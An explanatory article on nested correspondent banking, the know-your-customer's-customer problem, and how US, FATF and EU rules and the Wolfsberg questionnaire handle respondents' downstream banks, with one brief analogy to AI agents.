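# Nested Correspondent Banking and the Know-Your-Customer's-Customer Problem, with Its Lessons for AI Agents That Take Tasks from Unknown Principals

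## How a bank comes to move money for people it has never checked

Correspondent banking is an arrangement in which one bank, the correspondent, holds an account for another bank, the respondent, and makes payments through it. According to *Correspondent banking* (2016), a report by a group of central banks called the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, companies need these accounts to pay for goods abroad, and most money-transfer services depend on them even when the sender has no bank account.

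A respondent can let other banks send payments through its account with the correspondent. These nested banks are not customers of the correspondent and reach it only through the respondent. The correspondent then moves money for the nested banks' customers, usually without having checked any of them. If one of those customers turns out to be a money launderer or the target of sanctions, the correspondent may be held responsible for the payment. Bankers call this the know-your-customer's-customer (KYCC) problem. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, face a similar problem when a task reaches them through other agents and they cannot tell who first asked for it.

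### Why a bank needs an account at another bank

A dollar in a bank account is an entry in that bank's books. Moving it to a different bank means changing the entries at both. Two systems handle most large dollar payments. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs Fedwire, which moves money between accounts that banks hold at the Fed. The Clearing House, a private company, runs CHIPS, which offsets its members' payments against each other so that they need less cash to settle.

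Neither system is open to every bank. The Clearing House's *CHIPS Network Volume and Value Statistics* show that CHIPS had only 42 direct participants in April 2026, ten fewer than in 2012, and settled an average of $2.2 trillion a day. Other banks can send CHIPS payments through a participant, according to The Clearing House's *CHIPS*. Fedwire is open to far more US banks, but a bank needs a master account to use it directly. The St. Louis Fed's *Explaining the Federal Reserve's Master Accounts* (2026) describes this account as the main gateway to the Fed's services. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* explains that the law allows the Fed to open master accounts only for certain institutions, chiefly US banks and other deposit-takers, along with the Treasury and a few official bodies. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Master Account* indicates that US branches and agencies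 of foreign banks can also have one.

A foreign bank that wants to make dollar payments can set up a licensed office in the United States or open an account at a bank that already has access. Setting up an office is expensive. In a 2016 discussion paper, the Caribbean Development Bank considered whether banks in its region might found their own bank in the US, and warned that the licensing costs, the time and the operational risks could rule the idea out. Most small banks open an account instead, which makes them respondents.

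Other currencies work in much the same way, and two banks often provide this service to each other. A bank in Tokyo may hold yen for a bank in New York that holds dollars for it.

### One dollar payment, step by step

Suppose a boatyard on a small island buys a $40,000 engine from a manufacturer in Ohio. The boatyard's bank is a local savings bank with no account in New York. The savings bank keeps a dollar account at a larger regional bank in a neighbouring country, which keeps a dollar account at a correspondent in New York. In the terms above, the savings bank is the nested bank and the regional bank is the respondent.

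The bookkeeping follows the pattern that the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures drew for a payment through one intermediary, with one more bank in the chain. Leaving out fees and exchange rates, it goes like this:

1. The boatyard tells the savings bank to pay the manufacturer. The savings bank takes $40,000 out of the boatyard's account. It also lowers its own record of the dollars it has at the regional bank by the same sum.
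2. The savings bank sends the regional bank a payment message. The message contains the name of the boatyard (the originator), the name of the manufacturer (the beneficiary), the amount, and the bank that is to receive it.
3. The regional bank takes $40,000 out of the savings bank's account. It lowers its record of the dollars it has in New York and sends a message of its own to the correspondent.
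4. The correspondent compares the names in the message with sanctions lists. It takes $40,000 out of the regional bank's account and pays the manufacturer's bank through Fedwire or CHIPS. If the manufacturer's bank happens to have an account at the same correspondent, the correspondent can skip both systems and credit that account.
5. The manufacturer's bank adds $40,000 to the manufacturer's account.

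The messages between countries usually travel over SWIFT, a network that banks share. SWIFT carries instructions and no money, a point that US bank examiners find in the FFIEC's *Risks Associated with Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, part of the manual of the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, the joint body of US bank regulators. The money moves only when a bank changes a balance. (In a variant, the cover payment, the customer's instruction and the money take separate routes.)

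No dollars leave the island, because there were none on it. The savings bank's dollars are a claim on the regional bank, whose dollars are a claim on the bank in New York. The New York bank takes the $40,000 from its own customer, the regional bank. It never handles an account for the boatyard, which appears only as a line of text in the payment message.

| Bank | What it holds on the boatyard before the payment | What it holds afterwards | Its own customer in the chain |
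|---|---|---|---|
| Savings bank (nested) | A contract, an identity file and a record of past payments | The same, plus the order to pay | The boatyard |
| Regional bank (respondent) | Nothing | A payment message | The savings bank |
| New York bank (correspondent) | Nothing | A payment message, as complete as the earlier banks made it | The regional bank |
| Manufacturer's bank | Nothing | A payment message | The manufacturer |

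The correspondent first learns of the boatyard when the payment message arrives, and what it learns depends on what staff or software at two other banks put in it. A payment from a real boatyard and one from a shell company with "Boatyard" in its name would look the same to the correspondent in New York.

### Nested banks and payable-through accounts

Even without nesting, a correspondent handles money for strangers. If the boatyard had its account at the regional bank, the New York bank would still have no contract with the boatyard and no file on it, but only one bank would stand between them. Nesting adds a second bank, and there can be a third. According to the FFIEC's *Due Diligence Programs for Correspondent Accounts for Foreign Financial Institutions*, the respondent becomes "a conduit" for the correspondent's services.

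A payable-through account differs from a nested account, although both let outsiders use a correspondent account. With a payable-through account, the respondent gives its own customers direct use of its account in New York. They can write cheques on it and pay money into it much as an American customer would. One account may have several hundred or even thousands of signatories, and the FFIEC notes that the US bank may never have put them through its own account-opening checks.

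A payable-through account differs from nesting in who gives the correspondent its orders. The boatyard could write a cheque directly on a payable-through account in New York, and the correspondent would have some chance of seeing who uses the account, since the users sign for it. With nesting, the boatyard can give orders only to the savings bank, and everything that reaches New York comes from the regional bank. The correspondent therefore sees nested customers only in messages that other banks have written.

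A correspondent may not even know that an account has nested banks behind it. In its guidance *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing* (2026), the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision asks correspondents to make respondents disclose whether they serve nested banks, but notes in a footnote that this does not require a list of them. If the respondent does not disclose this, the correspondent has to infer nesting from payment traffic. The FFIEC suggests looking for payments to or from countries where the respondent has no known business, and for volumes well above what the correspondent expected.

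### What the correspondent answers for

Every bank has to check its own customers. Customer due diligence means identifying a customer, confirming the identity against reliable documents, and learning who really owns or controls the customer and what the account is for. It continues for as long as the account is open, because the bank also has to watch whether the payments fit what it was told. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision wants banks to use this information to build a profile of each customer or type of customer, so that unusual payments stand out. The savings bank would know the boatyard's owner, the normal size of its orders and the months when it sells nothing, so it would notice if the boatyard began paying for six engines a week.

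Two other controls apply to the payments themselves. Sanctions screening compares the names in a payment with official lists of people and organisations whose money banks must freeze. A bank files a suspicious activity report, which is confidential, to tell the authorities about a payment or customer it suspects. The New York bank has to apply both controls to the payments that pass through its accounts, whoever started them.

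The correspondent bank is much better placed to screen names than to spot suspicious payments. It can screen a customer using the payment message alone, as long as the name in it is true. But to recognize a suspicious payment, the bank needs to know what is normal for that customer. Whether $40,000 is a lot for this boatyard depends on information in a file held by the boatyard's own bank on the island.

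The know-your-customer's-customer (KYCC) problem is that the correspondent carries legal risk for payments by people whose identity files another firm holds, often in a country whose secrecy or privacy law limits what that firm may share. US rules impose no general duty to check a respondent's customers, but banks must still report suspicious activity and obey sanctions, and the FFIEC accepts that this may require asking about the business behind a payment. Mistakes can lead to fines, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision also lists investigation costs, frozen or seized assets, claims against the bank and the loss of its own funding.

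Banks have been unsure how far their checks must reach. In interviews for the 2016 report, some told the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures they believed they had to know their customers' customers, but there was no agreement on when or in how much detail. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets global standards against money laundering, complained that the term KYCC had caused much of the confusion.

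A correspondent with doubts about a payment can send the respondent a request for information. FATF's *Guidance on correspondent banking services* (2016) suggests asking, for example, how long the respondent has had the customer, where the customer's money comes from, and why the customer paid this particular counterparty. FATF notes that in practice correspondents send these requests after the payment is complete. Nesting makes the wait for answers longer because the regional bank does not have the boatyard's file either. It must put the same questions to the savings bank and pass the answers back, and by then any engine the boatyard bought has already shipped.

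The law may also keep the answer from reaching the correspondent. Banks and others who commented on a draft of the 2016 report told the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures that sharing customer information across borders could break national privacy rules. The committee suggested that respondents add a clause to their customer contracts allowing them to give information to other banks on request. Such a clause helps only where local law lets customers waive the protection, and with a nested bank it has to be in the nested bank's contracts too. Within a single banking group, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sees no good reason for any country to stop a branch or subsidiary from sending customer information to its head office. When the correspondent and respondent are unrelated, the Basel Committee says only, in a footnote, that the correspondent's ability to get information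 on a transaction may depend on what is legally or technically possible.

### Why the correspondent does not collect the files itself

Suppose a correspondent bank has 1,000 respondents, each respondent serves 20 nested banks, and each nested bank has 50,000 customers. The first figure is modest, since large international banks typically serve thousands of other banks, according to FATF. The other two are invented but not unreasonable.

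1,000 respondents × 20 nested banks × 50,000 customers = 1,000,000,000 customers

That is a billion people and companies, not counting the respondents' own customers. Some would be counted more than once, because a company may use several banks and a nested bank may use several respondents. If half were duplicates, 500 million would be left. At ten minutes a file, checking the full billion would take about 167 million hours, or a year's work for more than 80,000 people, and some files would be out of date before the work was finished.

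The sum overstates the job in one way, because most customers of a savings bank on a small island will never send a dollar abroad. If one in a hundred did so in a given year, the billion would shrink to 10 million. But the correspondent cannot tell beforehand which customers those will be, so it would have to check them as their payments came in. The Clearing House reports that CHIPS handled about 660,000 payments a day in early 2026, including domestic ones, or nearly 16,000 for each participant. No bank opens identity files at that rate, so correspondents rely on the respondent's checks, on software that searches for odd patterns, and on questions about the few payments that the software picks out.

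Another objection is that the savings bank has already checked the boatyard, and it can do so far better than a compliance officer in New York who has never seen the place. A second file adds cost and very little knowledge if the savings bank did the work honestly, and if it didn't, a copy of its file is no more reliable than the original.

### What nesting is good for

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision calls nesting an integral and "generally legitimate" part of correspondent banking, mainly because it lets regional banks connect to the international system small local banks that have no other way in.

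Suppose, for illustration, that a correspondent spends $50,000 a year vetting and monitoring one respondent. If that respondent is a savings bank that sends 500 payments a year in dollars, the cost is $100 per payment before anyone makes a profit. If ten such banks share a regional bank's account, the cost falls to $10 per payment, plus whatever the regional bank spends on checking the ten. That spending may be worthwhile, because a nearby bank often knows the local banks, their owners and their regulator better than a correspondent in New York does. Under the Basel guidance, correspondents assessing risk should consider whether the nested banks are in the respondent's own country.

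Such access matters a great deal to small countries. Island economies in the South Pacific rely largely on remittances from relatives abroad, foreign aid and tourism, all of which bring in foreign currency. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific* (2023) points out that local banks there are often small and have no foreign offices to make the payments themselves. Without a direct or indirect correspondent, such a bank can do little to get money from Auckland to a family waiting for it.

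The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures nonetheless reported in 2016 that correspondents were scaling back nested business because they saw it as riskier than ordinary respondent accounts. In the same year, the Caribbean Development Bank listed nesting among the options for Caribbean banks that were losing their direct accounts, though it expected correspondents to demand extra checks and senior approval first. When a small bank loses its New York account and returns as a nested bank, it brings the same customers, but there is now one more bank between them and the correspondent.

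## What the law requires a correspondent bank to know

*Report on Correspondent Banking* (2001) found that at the end of the 1990s, US banks rarely asked their respondents whether other banks were sending payments through the respondents' accounts. Staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations wrote the report after a year-long inquiry for Senator Carl Levin. Later that year Congress turned several of the staff's concerns into law, and the US rules on nested banks still reflect what looked dangerous in 2001.

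### The Senate investigation of 2001

The staff surveyed 20 banks that offered correspondent accounts in the United States, subpoenaed documents from 19 US banks and wrote ten detailed case histories. They considered these kinds of foreign bank especially risky:

- shell banks, which have a licence but no office in any country
- offshore banks, whose licence bars them from serving citizens of the country that issued it or from dealing in its currency
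- banks with licences from countries that do not cooperate with international efforts against money laundering

Some shell banks reached the dollar system as nested banks. Hanover Bank was licensed in Antigua but operated mainly from its owner's home in Ireland. Irish banking authorities did not know of its connection to Ireland, and Antiguan regulators did not go there to examine it. Hanover's dollars moved through Standard Bank in Jersey, whose own correspondent was Harris Bank International in New York. In another case, an offshore bank let at least six shell banks use its US accounts. One US bank discovered by chance that a foreign bank it would have turned away was already using another bank's account there.

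Two habits help explain why banks asked so little. They took a valid foreign licence as proof that a bank was in good standing. They also investigated a foreign bank carefully if they were lending it money, but much less if it only paid them fees for wire transfers, because then they had no loan to lose. The riskiest foreign banks seldom borrowed, so they avoided careful investigation.

Some banks did not know their own client lists well. Two told the staff that they had a policy against opening accounts for offshore or shell banks, then changed their answers when the staff showed them that they had such clients. At the American banks in the survey, each manager looked after 40 or 50 respondents on average.

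The staff picked their cases from US court proceedings over money laundering, so we cannot tell from them how common the abuse was. The finding that banks did not ask about nesting is better supported, because several banks were surprised when the investigators told them which foreign banks they were serving.

*Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2001) compared foreign banks with imported meat, which the United States accepts only from countries whose inspection systems meet its standards. Levin wanted to ban accounts for shell banks and raised the idea of banning offshore banks that no regulator examined. He also complained that fraud victims and police had great trouble seizing a criminal's money from a correspondent account. Because the account belonged to the respondent, victims and police had to sue the respondent in its own country or show that it was at fault.

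### The USA PATRIOT Act

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks. Three of its provisions shape what a US correspondent bank has to know.

Section 313 bans US banks from holding correspondent accounts for foreign shell banks. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Special Due Diligence for Correspondent Accounts and Private Banking Accounts*, a bank is a shell unless it has a fixed address in a country where it may do business, at least one full-time employee there, operating records on the premises, and a licensing authority that can inspect it. The ban does not cover a shell bank that a regulator supervises and that belongs to a bank with real offices.

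The ban also extends to nested shell banks. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, implemented section 313 through a rule titled *Anti-Money Laundering Requirements*. The rule requires a correspondent to take reasonable steps to ensure that no respondent is passing the correspondent's services on to a shell bank. The correspondent must do this for every foreign bank that has a US correspondent account with it, whatever that bank's licence.

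The law treats the correspondent as meeting this duty if the respondent certifies on a form, at least once every three years, that it complies itself. A correspondent that has reason to doubt a certificate must ask the respondent to confirm or correct it, and must close the account if it has no satisfactory answer after 90 days. The New York bank in the boatyard example could therefore satisfy section 313 without learning the name of any nested bank. But a certificate may be wrong if the respondent is mistaken or lies. Levin recounted that Citibank's manager for Federal Bank, a shell bank with a Bahamas licence, said Federal Bank had lied to him.

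Section 319(b) is about records. The correspondent must keep a record in the United States of who owns each respondent whose shares are not publicly traded, and of a US resident who has agreed to accept legal papers on the respondent's behalf. The Treasury Secretary and the Attorney General can subpoena records from a foreign bank that has a US correspondent account, including records it keeps abroad. Investigators may therefore obtain a customer file that the correspondent has never seen. But a nested bank has no US account of its own, so an investigator looking for the boatyard's file would have to start with the regional bank, which holds only payment messages. (Another part of section 319 dealt with Levin's complaint about seizures, by letting the government take an equal sum from the respondent's US account.)

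Section 312 of the USA PATRIOT Act requires financial institutions to have due diligence procedures for detecting and reporting money laundering through accounts they hold for foreign customers. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering Programs; Special Due Diligence Programs for Certain Foreign Accounts* turned this requirement into detailed rules, and those for correspondent accounts are now at 31 CFR 1010.610.

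### The US due diligence rule, duty by duty

Paragraph (a) of the rule applies to accounts for all foreign financial institutions, a term that includes currency dealers and money transmitters as well as banks. For each account the correspondent must:

1. Decide whether the respondent is one of the foreign banks for which the rule demands enhanced due diligence.
2. Assess the risk of money laundering. The factors include the respondent's business and markets, the purpose of the account and the activity expected in it, the length of the relationship, the quality of supervision in the country that licensed the respondent, and whatever the correspondent knows or can reasonably find out about the respondent's record.
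3. Apply controls that suit the risk, including a periodic review of whether the activity in the account fits what the correspondent learned when it opened the account.

The FFIEC tells its examiners that this review does not ordinarily cover every transaction. None of the duties in paragraph (a) mentions nested banks.

Paragraph (b) sets out the enhanced duties. The correspondent must watch the account more closely, which may include reviewing the respondent's anti-money-laundering programme. If the respondent's shares are not publicly traded, the correspondent must identify everyone who owns 10% or more of any class of them. It must also find out whether the respondent holds accounts for other foreign banks that use the US account. If so, it must take reasonable steps to get the information it needs to assess and reduce the risk, "including, as appropriate, the identity of those foreign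 banks."

The words "as appropriate" mean that even under enhanced due diligence, the correspondent does not always need the names of the nested banks. The correspondent decides whether it needs them, though an examiner may later disagree.

Paragraph (c) limits the enhanced duties to foreign banks that operate under one of these licences:

- an offshore licence
- a licence from a country that an international body has designated as non-cooperative, if the United States belongs to that body and agrees with the designation
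- a licence from a country that the Treasury has singled out for special measures because of money laundering

This list is close to the Senate staff's list of risky banks. It omits shell banks because section 313 bans them, and it adds the last item, which relies on section 311 of the same act. Section 311 lets the Treasury restrict or cut off foreign banks' access to US accounts.

Paragraph (d) requires the correspondent to have procedures for cases where it cannot do the required checks. These must set out when it should refuse to open an account, suspend transactions, file a suspicious activity report or close the account.

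For all other respondents, the correspondent decides whether to ask about nesting based on its view of the risk. The FFIEC says that a bank "may choose to request" that a respondent disclose nested relationships. Guidance from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is firmer and calls for disclosure whenever an account is opened or reviewed, but US banks answer to US law and their examiners.

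Because the compulsory question is tied to the foreign bank's licence, a correspondent bank can easily tell when it must ask. But the licence does not show how much nested business the foreign bank has. A foreign bank with an ordinary licence may serve 200 nested banks without triggering the question, while a tiny offshore bank that serves none will always trigger it.

The Senate staff's report suggests that this gap matters. It lists twelve high-risk foreign banks, two of which, European Bank in Vanuatu and Swiss American National Bank in Antigua, had ordinary licences. Neither country was on the June 2000 international list of non-cooperative countries. If today's rule had applied then, a US correspondent would not have had to ask either bank about nesting unless the Treasury had singled out its country.

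The general duties took effect in July 2006 for new accounts and the enhanced duties in February 2008. In the meantime, most banks had to follow the text of the act. The rule still had the wording described above in May 2025. In late April 2026, *Special Standards of Diligence; Prohibitions; and Special Measures*, the part of the Code of Federal Regulations for banks, still listed both the due diligence requirement and the ban on accounts for shell banks.

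### Recommendation 13 and the 2016 guidance

Most other countries base their rules on the FATF's recommendations, which governments are supposed to write into national law. Recommendation 13 covers cross-border correspondent accounts. Before opening one, a bank must understand the respondent's business, find out its reputation and how well its regulator supervises it, and assess its anti-money-laundering controls. Senior management must approve the relationship, and each bank must be clear about its own responsibilities. The recommendation also bans accounts for shell banks and has a separate rule for payable-through accounts.

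The 2016 guidance is not binding, but it explains how to do this in much more detail than the recommendation. For example, a correspondent should confirm that someone independent audits the respondent's controls, and in riskier cases it may interview the respondent's compliance officers or visit its offices. FATF rules out simplified checks for any foreign respondent that sends payments on behalf of others.

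Nesting gets much more attention in this guidance than in the US rule. According to FATF, a correspondent that permits nesting should know that the nested banks exist and where they do business. It should also understand how the respondent controls those relationships, including whether the respondent has enough staff and suitable software to review the payments. The respondent should format its payment messages so that all parties are visible. FATF also suggests that a respondent could keep a separate account for nested business, which would let the correspondent see that traffic separately from other payments.

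FATF expects a correspondent to have ways of detecting nested banks that the respondent has not disclosed, and to follow up when it finds one. The US rule on shell banks is less demanding, because it lets a correspondent accept the respondent's certificate unless the correspondent has reason to doubt it.

### Whether correspondents must know their customers' customers

FATF wrote the guidance partly to end the confusion over KYCC. The guidance states that there is "no expectation, intention or requirement" for correspondents to perform due diligence on their respondents' customers. But it also lists tasks that a correspondent can hardly do without learning about those customers.

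When a correspondent asks about an unusual payment, for example, it can also ask who owns the customer's company. If the respondent does not answer in time or in enough detail, the correspondent may report the payment as suspicious and reassess the whole relationship. The passage on nesting goes further. It says the correspondent should be "duly informed" about the transactions of the nested banks' customers, such as the boatyard, which is a customer's customer's customer of the New York bank.

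The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, reported that banks named uncertainty about know-your-customer's-customer (KYCC) requirements among their main reasons for cutting back correspondent relationships. They feared, with reason, that having to monitor payments would in practice impose a duty that regulators had said they did not have.

Suppose the regional bank normally sends $50 million a month through New York, and the boatyard starts buying six engines a week at $40,000 each. That adds about $1 million a month, or 2%, and a review of the account as a whole would probably miss it. To catch it, the New York bank needs software that adds up payments by sender, and some idea of what a boatyard on a small island might reasonably spend. It may then ask who owns the boatyard and where the money comes from. By then it has much of what belongs in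 a customer file, even though the boatyard is not its customer. If it had never looked, an examiner could have objected that its monitoring was too weak.

In August 2016, the US Treasury and banking agencies issued a joint fact sheet on correspondent banking. JD Supra's *Treasury and Other Agencies Issue Guidance to Banks on Correspondent Accounts* reported their statement that US rules contain no general requirement for banks to perform due diligence on a foreign institution's customers. FATF adds that the correspondent is monitoring the respondent, and that any question about one of the respondent's customers should concern the particular payment that set off an alert.

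No bank could check every customer in advance, but a few people could ask about the payments that software flags. An average CHIPS participant handles nearly 16,000 payments a day, so if software flags one in a thousand, the bank has about 16 to ask about.

According to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a bank that lets another firm check the identity of one of its own customers must obtain the resulting information immediately and remains responsible for the checks. A correspondent doesn't have these duties for the boatyard, because the correspondent's customer is the regional bank. The committee adds that nobody expects a correspondent to duplicate the customer data that its respondents hold.

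The rules are coherent about what a correspondent must keep on file, but much vaguer about how many questions it should have asked by the time something goes wrong. FATF declined to write a definitive list of high-risk relationships because it feared that banks would tick boxes instead of thinking about risk, or would drop every respondent on the list. That is a sensible reason, but it means a bank can never be sure that it has done enough.

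Under the shell bank rule, by contrast, a correspondent knows exactly which certificate it needs and how often to renew it, but learns very little from the certificate about the nested banks. To give correspondents the same certainty about monitoring, a regulator would have to specify which payments they don't need to investigate, and criminals could use that list to avoid detection.

### The stricter rule for payable-through accounts

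For payable-through accounts, FATF expects the correspondent to be able to identify the person ultimately using the account. The correspondent must also be satisfied that the respondent has checked the customers who have direct access to the account and can provide its information on any of them. No comparable rule covers the customers of a nested bank.

Nesting hides more, yet the stricter rule covers people whom the correspondent can name, partly because such a rule is easier to write. These people also give the correspondent orders directly, so apart from the paperwork they resemble its own customers.

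The rule affected only part of the market, because only six of the banks in the Senate staff's survey offered payable-through accounts, which a US bank regulator had identified in 1995 as a high risk for money laundering. A respondent can also avoid the rule by taking its customers' orders itself and sending the payments on in its own messages. The correspondent would then know less about the same customers.

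The US requirement is narrower. The Code of Federal Regulations specifically requires a correspondent to obtain information, "as appropriate", on who can direct payments through the account, who owns the money and where it comes from. This applies only if the respondent has one of the licences that trigger enhanced due diligence. For other respondents, the correspondent considers these questions as part of its general assessment of risk.

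### Article 36 of the EU regulation

The European Union's *Specific enhanced due diligence measures for cross-border correspondent relationships* (2024), Article 36 of Regulation 2024/1624, follows Recommendation 13 closely. The regulation applies from 10 July 2027. Until then, banks follow national laws based on an older EU directive.

Article 36(1) covers relationships in which an EU institution carries out payments with a respondent outside the Union. The correspondent must gather enough information to "understand fully" the respondent's business, and use public sources to judge its reputation and supervision. It must assess the respondent's controls, obtain senior management's approval and document what each institution is responsible for. For payable-through accounts, it must be satisfied that the respondent has verified its customers' identities, keeps its checks up to date and can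 supply the data on request. (The article also requires banks to document a decision to end a relationship for reasons of policy on money laundering.)

The article does not mention nested banks. Its general wording implies that a correspondent should know if a respondent makes half its money by serving other banks, since it could hardly claim to understand the respondent fully without knowing this. The article does not specify whether the correspondent needs to know the nested banks' names or only that they exist.

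Unlike the US rule, Article 36(1) applies to every respondent outside the Union, whatever its licence. It also requires senior approval and a record of responsibilities, which the US rule does not. The FFIEC notes that a written agreement with the respondent is optional.

### One respondent under each set of rules

Suppose the regional bank from the boatyard example has an ordinary licence from a country that is on no watchlist. A local family owns all of it. It serves ten savings banks, including the boatyard's, and gives 40 trading companies cheque books for its dollar account in New York. It also has a euro account in Frankfurt on the same terms, and the new EU regulation already applies to that account.

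| What the correspondent has to find out | US rule, ordinary licence | US rule, if the licence were offshore | FATF standard and guidance | EU Article 36(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the regional bank serves other banks | Only whether it serves shell banks; beyond that, it depends on risk | Yes | Yes, including any it has not disclosed | Not mentioned, though it bears on understanding the business |
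| The names of the ten savings banks | No fixed duty | "As appropriate" | No express duty, but it should know where they do business | No express duty |
| Who the 40 trading companies are | No specific duty | Information on who directs payments and owns the money, as appropriate | It must be able to identify them and obtain their data on request | It must be satisfied that the regional bank has checked them, and be able to obtain their data |
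| Who the boatyard is | No duty to check it in advance | No duty to check it in advance | No duty to check it in advance | No duty to check it in advance |

The type of licence the regional bank holds matters a great deal in New York but not in Frankfurt. If the licence is an ordinary one, the New York bank might decide that the risk is low, collect a certificate about shell banks every three years, and never ask about the ten savings banks. That would be lawful if its reasons were sound and its monitoring was good enough to detect suspicious payments. A cautious bank would ask anyway, because it would have to explain itself if one of the ten turned out to be laundering money.

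Suppose one of the savings banks starts sending payments for an eleventh bank, which the regional bank has never heard of. Even if the regional bank had an offshore licence, the question that US law requires would not clearly cover the eleventh bank, because the question concerns banks for which the respondent itself holds accounts. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision comes closer to covering this case by suggesting that correspondents consider whether a respondent lets its nested banks offer correspondent services of their own. But the regional bank can answer only for the services it knows about.

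## The Wolfsberg questionnaire: a respondent bank's statement about itself

A certificate about shell banks covers only one of the things a correspondent has to find out. To learn about a respondent's owners, customers and controls, the correspondent usually starts with a form that the respondent fills in about itself. The best known is the Wolfsberg Group's Correspondent Banking Due Diligence Questionnaire.

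The Wolfsberg Group is an association of 12 global banks that writes guidance on financial crime. It is named after the Swiss château where it first met in 2000. *Wolfsberg Group*, a glossary entry by the software company ThetaRay, lists Citi, JPMorgan Chase, HSBC and Deutsche Bank among the members. The Group's documents are not law, but its members manage a large share of the world's correspondent accounts, so a bank that wants such an account has good reason to fill in its questionnaire.

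### From 28 questions to 132

The Group issued its first questionnaire, with 27 questions, in 2004 and added a 28th, on staff training, in 2014. Most banks put a completed copy on their websites. According to the Wolfsberg Group's *The Wolfsberg Correspondent Banking Due Diligence Questionnaire (CBDDQ) Publication Guidance* (2018), these copies eventually stopped giving correspondents any important information. Correspondents wrote longer forms of their own, and a respondent with several correspondents had to answer much the same questions repeatedly.

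In 2015 the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures suggested that the Group help define a standard set of data. The Group merged its members' own questionnaires with those of two companies that run shared databases. It removed duplicates and questions that produced documents nobody reviewed, and took comments from British and American regulators. The regulators wanted a separate form for each legal entity, because until then a banking group had given one set of answers for all its companies. Branches are not separate legal entities, so a head office still normally answers for them and notes any differences.

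Banks first saw the new questionnaire in October 2017, and the Wolfsberg Group published it in February 2018. It had 110 questions, according to the Group's *Wolfsberg Frequently Asked Questions ("FAQs") on Correspondent Banking Questionnaire v1.0* (2018). The current version, 1.4, dates from 10 February 2023. Its additions include a part on fraud and a question on whistleblowing, according to the Group's *Publication of the CBDDQ, FCCQ, Guidance, Glossary and FAQs* (2023). In May 2026, it was still the newest version on the Group's resource page, *Correspondent Banking and Payments*.

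### What the respondent has to answer

Version 1.4 has 132 numbered questions in 14 parts. Each part ends with the same two questions, on whether the answers hold for every branch and whether the bank wants to add anything. That leaves 104 substantive questions, many with long lists of sub-questions. Most need only a yes or a no.

The Wolfsberg Group's form (2023) starts with ownership. A privately owned bank lists everyone who holds 10% or more of it. Every bank names its regulator and states whether it has an offshore licence, which under the US rule determines whether a correspondent must ask about nesting. The next part covers products and services, such as payable-through accounts and cross-border cash shipments. Later the bank states which of 24 types of customer, from embassies to used-car dealers, it bans, restricts or checks more closely.

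Most of the remaining questions are about controls. The bank gives the size of its compliance department and the smallest shareholding at which it identifies a customer's owners. It states whether it monitors payments by software or by hand, and whether it answers requests for information "in a timely manner". It names the official sanctions lists it uses and states how many days it takes to load updates. It also states whether it has controls against stripping, which means removing or altering information in a payment message so that later banks cannot see who is involved. Other parts cover bribery, training and audit.

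The head of correspondent banking and the money laundering reporting officer, who manages reports to the authorities, sign the declaration at the end. Each certifies that the answers are "complete and correct to my honest belief". The bank also commits to updating the form at least every 18 months.

### The questions on nested banks

Question 19 covers nesting, which the Group usually calls "downstream" banking. The respondent states whether it offers correspondent accounts to domestic banks, foreign banks and money transmitters. For each type of customer, it also states whether it allows downstream relationships and whether it has procedures for identifying them.

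The wording is ambiguous. The question about domestic banks is whether the respondent allows these clients to "provide downstream relationships", which seems to mean whether they may serve other banks. The question about foreign banks is whether the respondent allows "downstream relationships with foreign banks", which could mean the same thing or any account for a foreign bank.

Suppose the regional bank in the boatyard example serves several foreign savings banks but forbids them to serve anyone else. It could honestly answer yes or no. If it answers no, an analyst in New York who overlooks the earlier question on accounts for foreign banks may conclude that the regional bank has no nested banks.

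The form has no questions about how many nested banks there are, what they are called or where they do business. The Wolfsberg Group's *Financial Crime Principles for Correspondent Banking 2022* (2022) partly fills this gap, though it doesn't call for a list of names either. Under the principles, when a respondent serves other institutions, the correspondent should take reasonable steps to understand what types of institutions they are. It may also consider where those institutions and their customers are and how large the business is, and it should consider how far the respondent examines the nested banks' own controls.

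### A completed form from Bangladesh

The Wolfsberg Group does not require banks to publish their answers, and warns that criminals could use them to find ways around a bank's controls. Some banks still do, including Community Bank Bangladesh, which was founded in Dhaka in 2018 and has between 501 and 1,000 employees. Its *Wolfsberg Group Correspondent Banking Due Diligence Questionnaire (CBDDQ)* is a signed copy of version 1.4.

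A correspondent can tell from the form that this is a fairly ordinary commercial bank. It lends to households and companies, finances trade and handles remittances. It has no foreign branches, offshore licence or payable-through accounts, and it has few customers who live abroad. It does not accept gambling or cryptocurrency businesses as customers, and it checks both customers and payments against the UN, US, British and EU sanctions lists.

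In one text box, the bank states that for some services to people without an account, staff take only a name and a contact number if the sum is no more than 50,000 taka. This answer is more informative than the ticks around it.

The correspondent can confirm the licence with Bangladesh's central bank and look for news of penalties or scandals. These answers should prompt further questions:

| What the bank answered | What the correspondent should ask |
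|---|---|
| A police trust owns almost all the shares, but the state does not own 25% or more | Who appoints the trustees, and do any of them hold senior public office? |
| It offers accounts to domestic and foreign banks, but allows no downstream relationships | Will those banks' payments pass through the correspondent's account? If so, which banks are they? |
| Its compliance department has between one and ten full-time staff | How many alerts do they review each month, and how many are waiting? |
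| It updates its policies at least once a year, but elsewhere states that it revises them every other year | What is the date of the current policy, and what changed? |
| It reviews some customers every one or two years and others after five years or more | Which customers wait five years? |

None of these answers is evidence of wrongdoing. The state may well have no legal claim to the trust's shares, and the bank says it also reviews its policies whenever regulations change. The answers on nesting are consistent if "downstream" refers to a further layer of banks, or if the bank's clients use their accounts only for local payments. Which explanation is right matters a great deal to a correspondent, but it cannot tell from the form alone.

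If I were a New York compliance officer with a single phone call to make, I would press hardest on the staffing answer.

At most ten people check alerts, answer other banks' questions and carry out the extra checks that the bank promises on the form for charities, money transmitters and several other kinds of customer. Whether ten is enough depends on the number of alerts, which the form doesn't cover.

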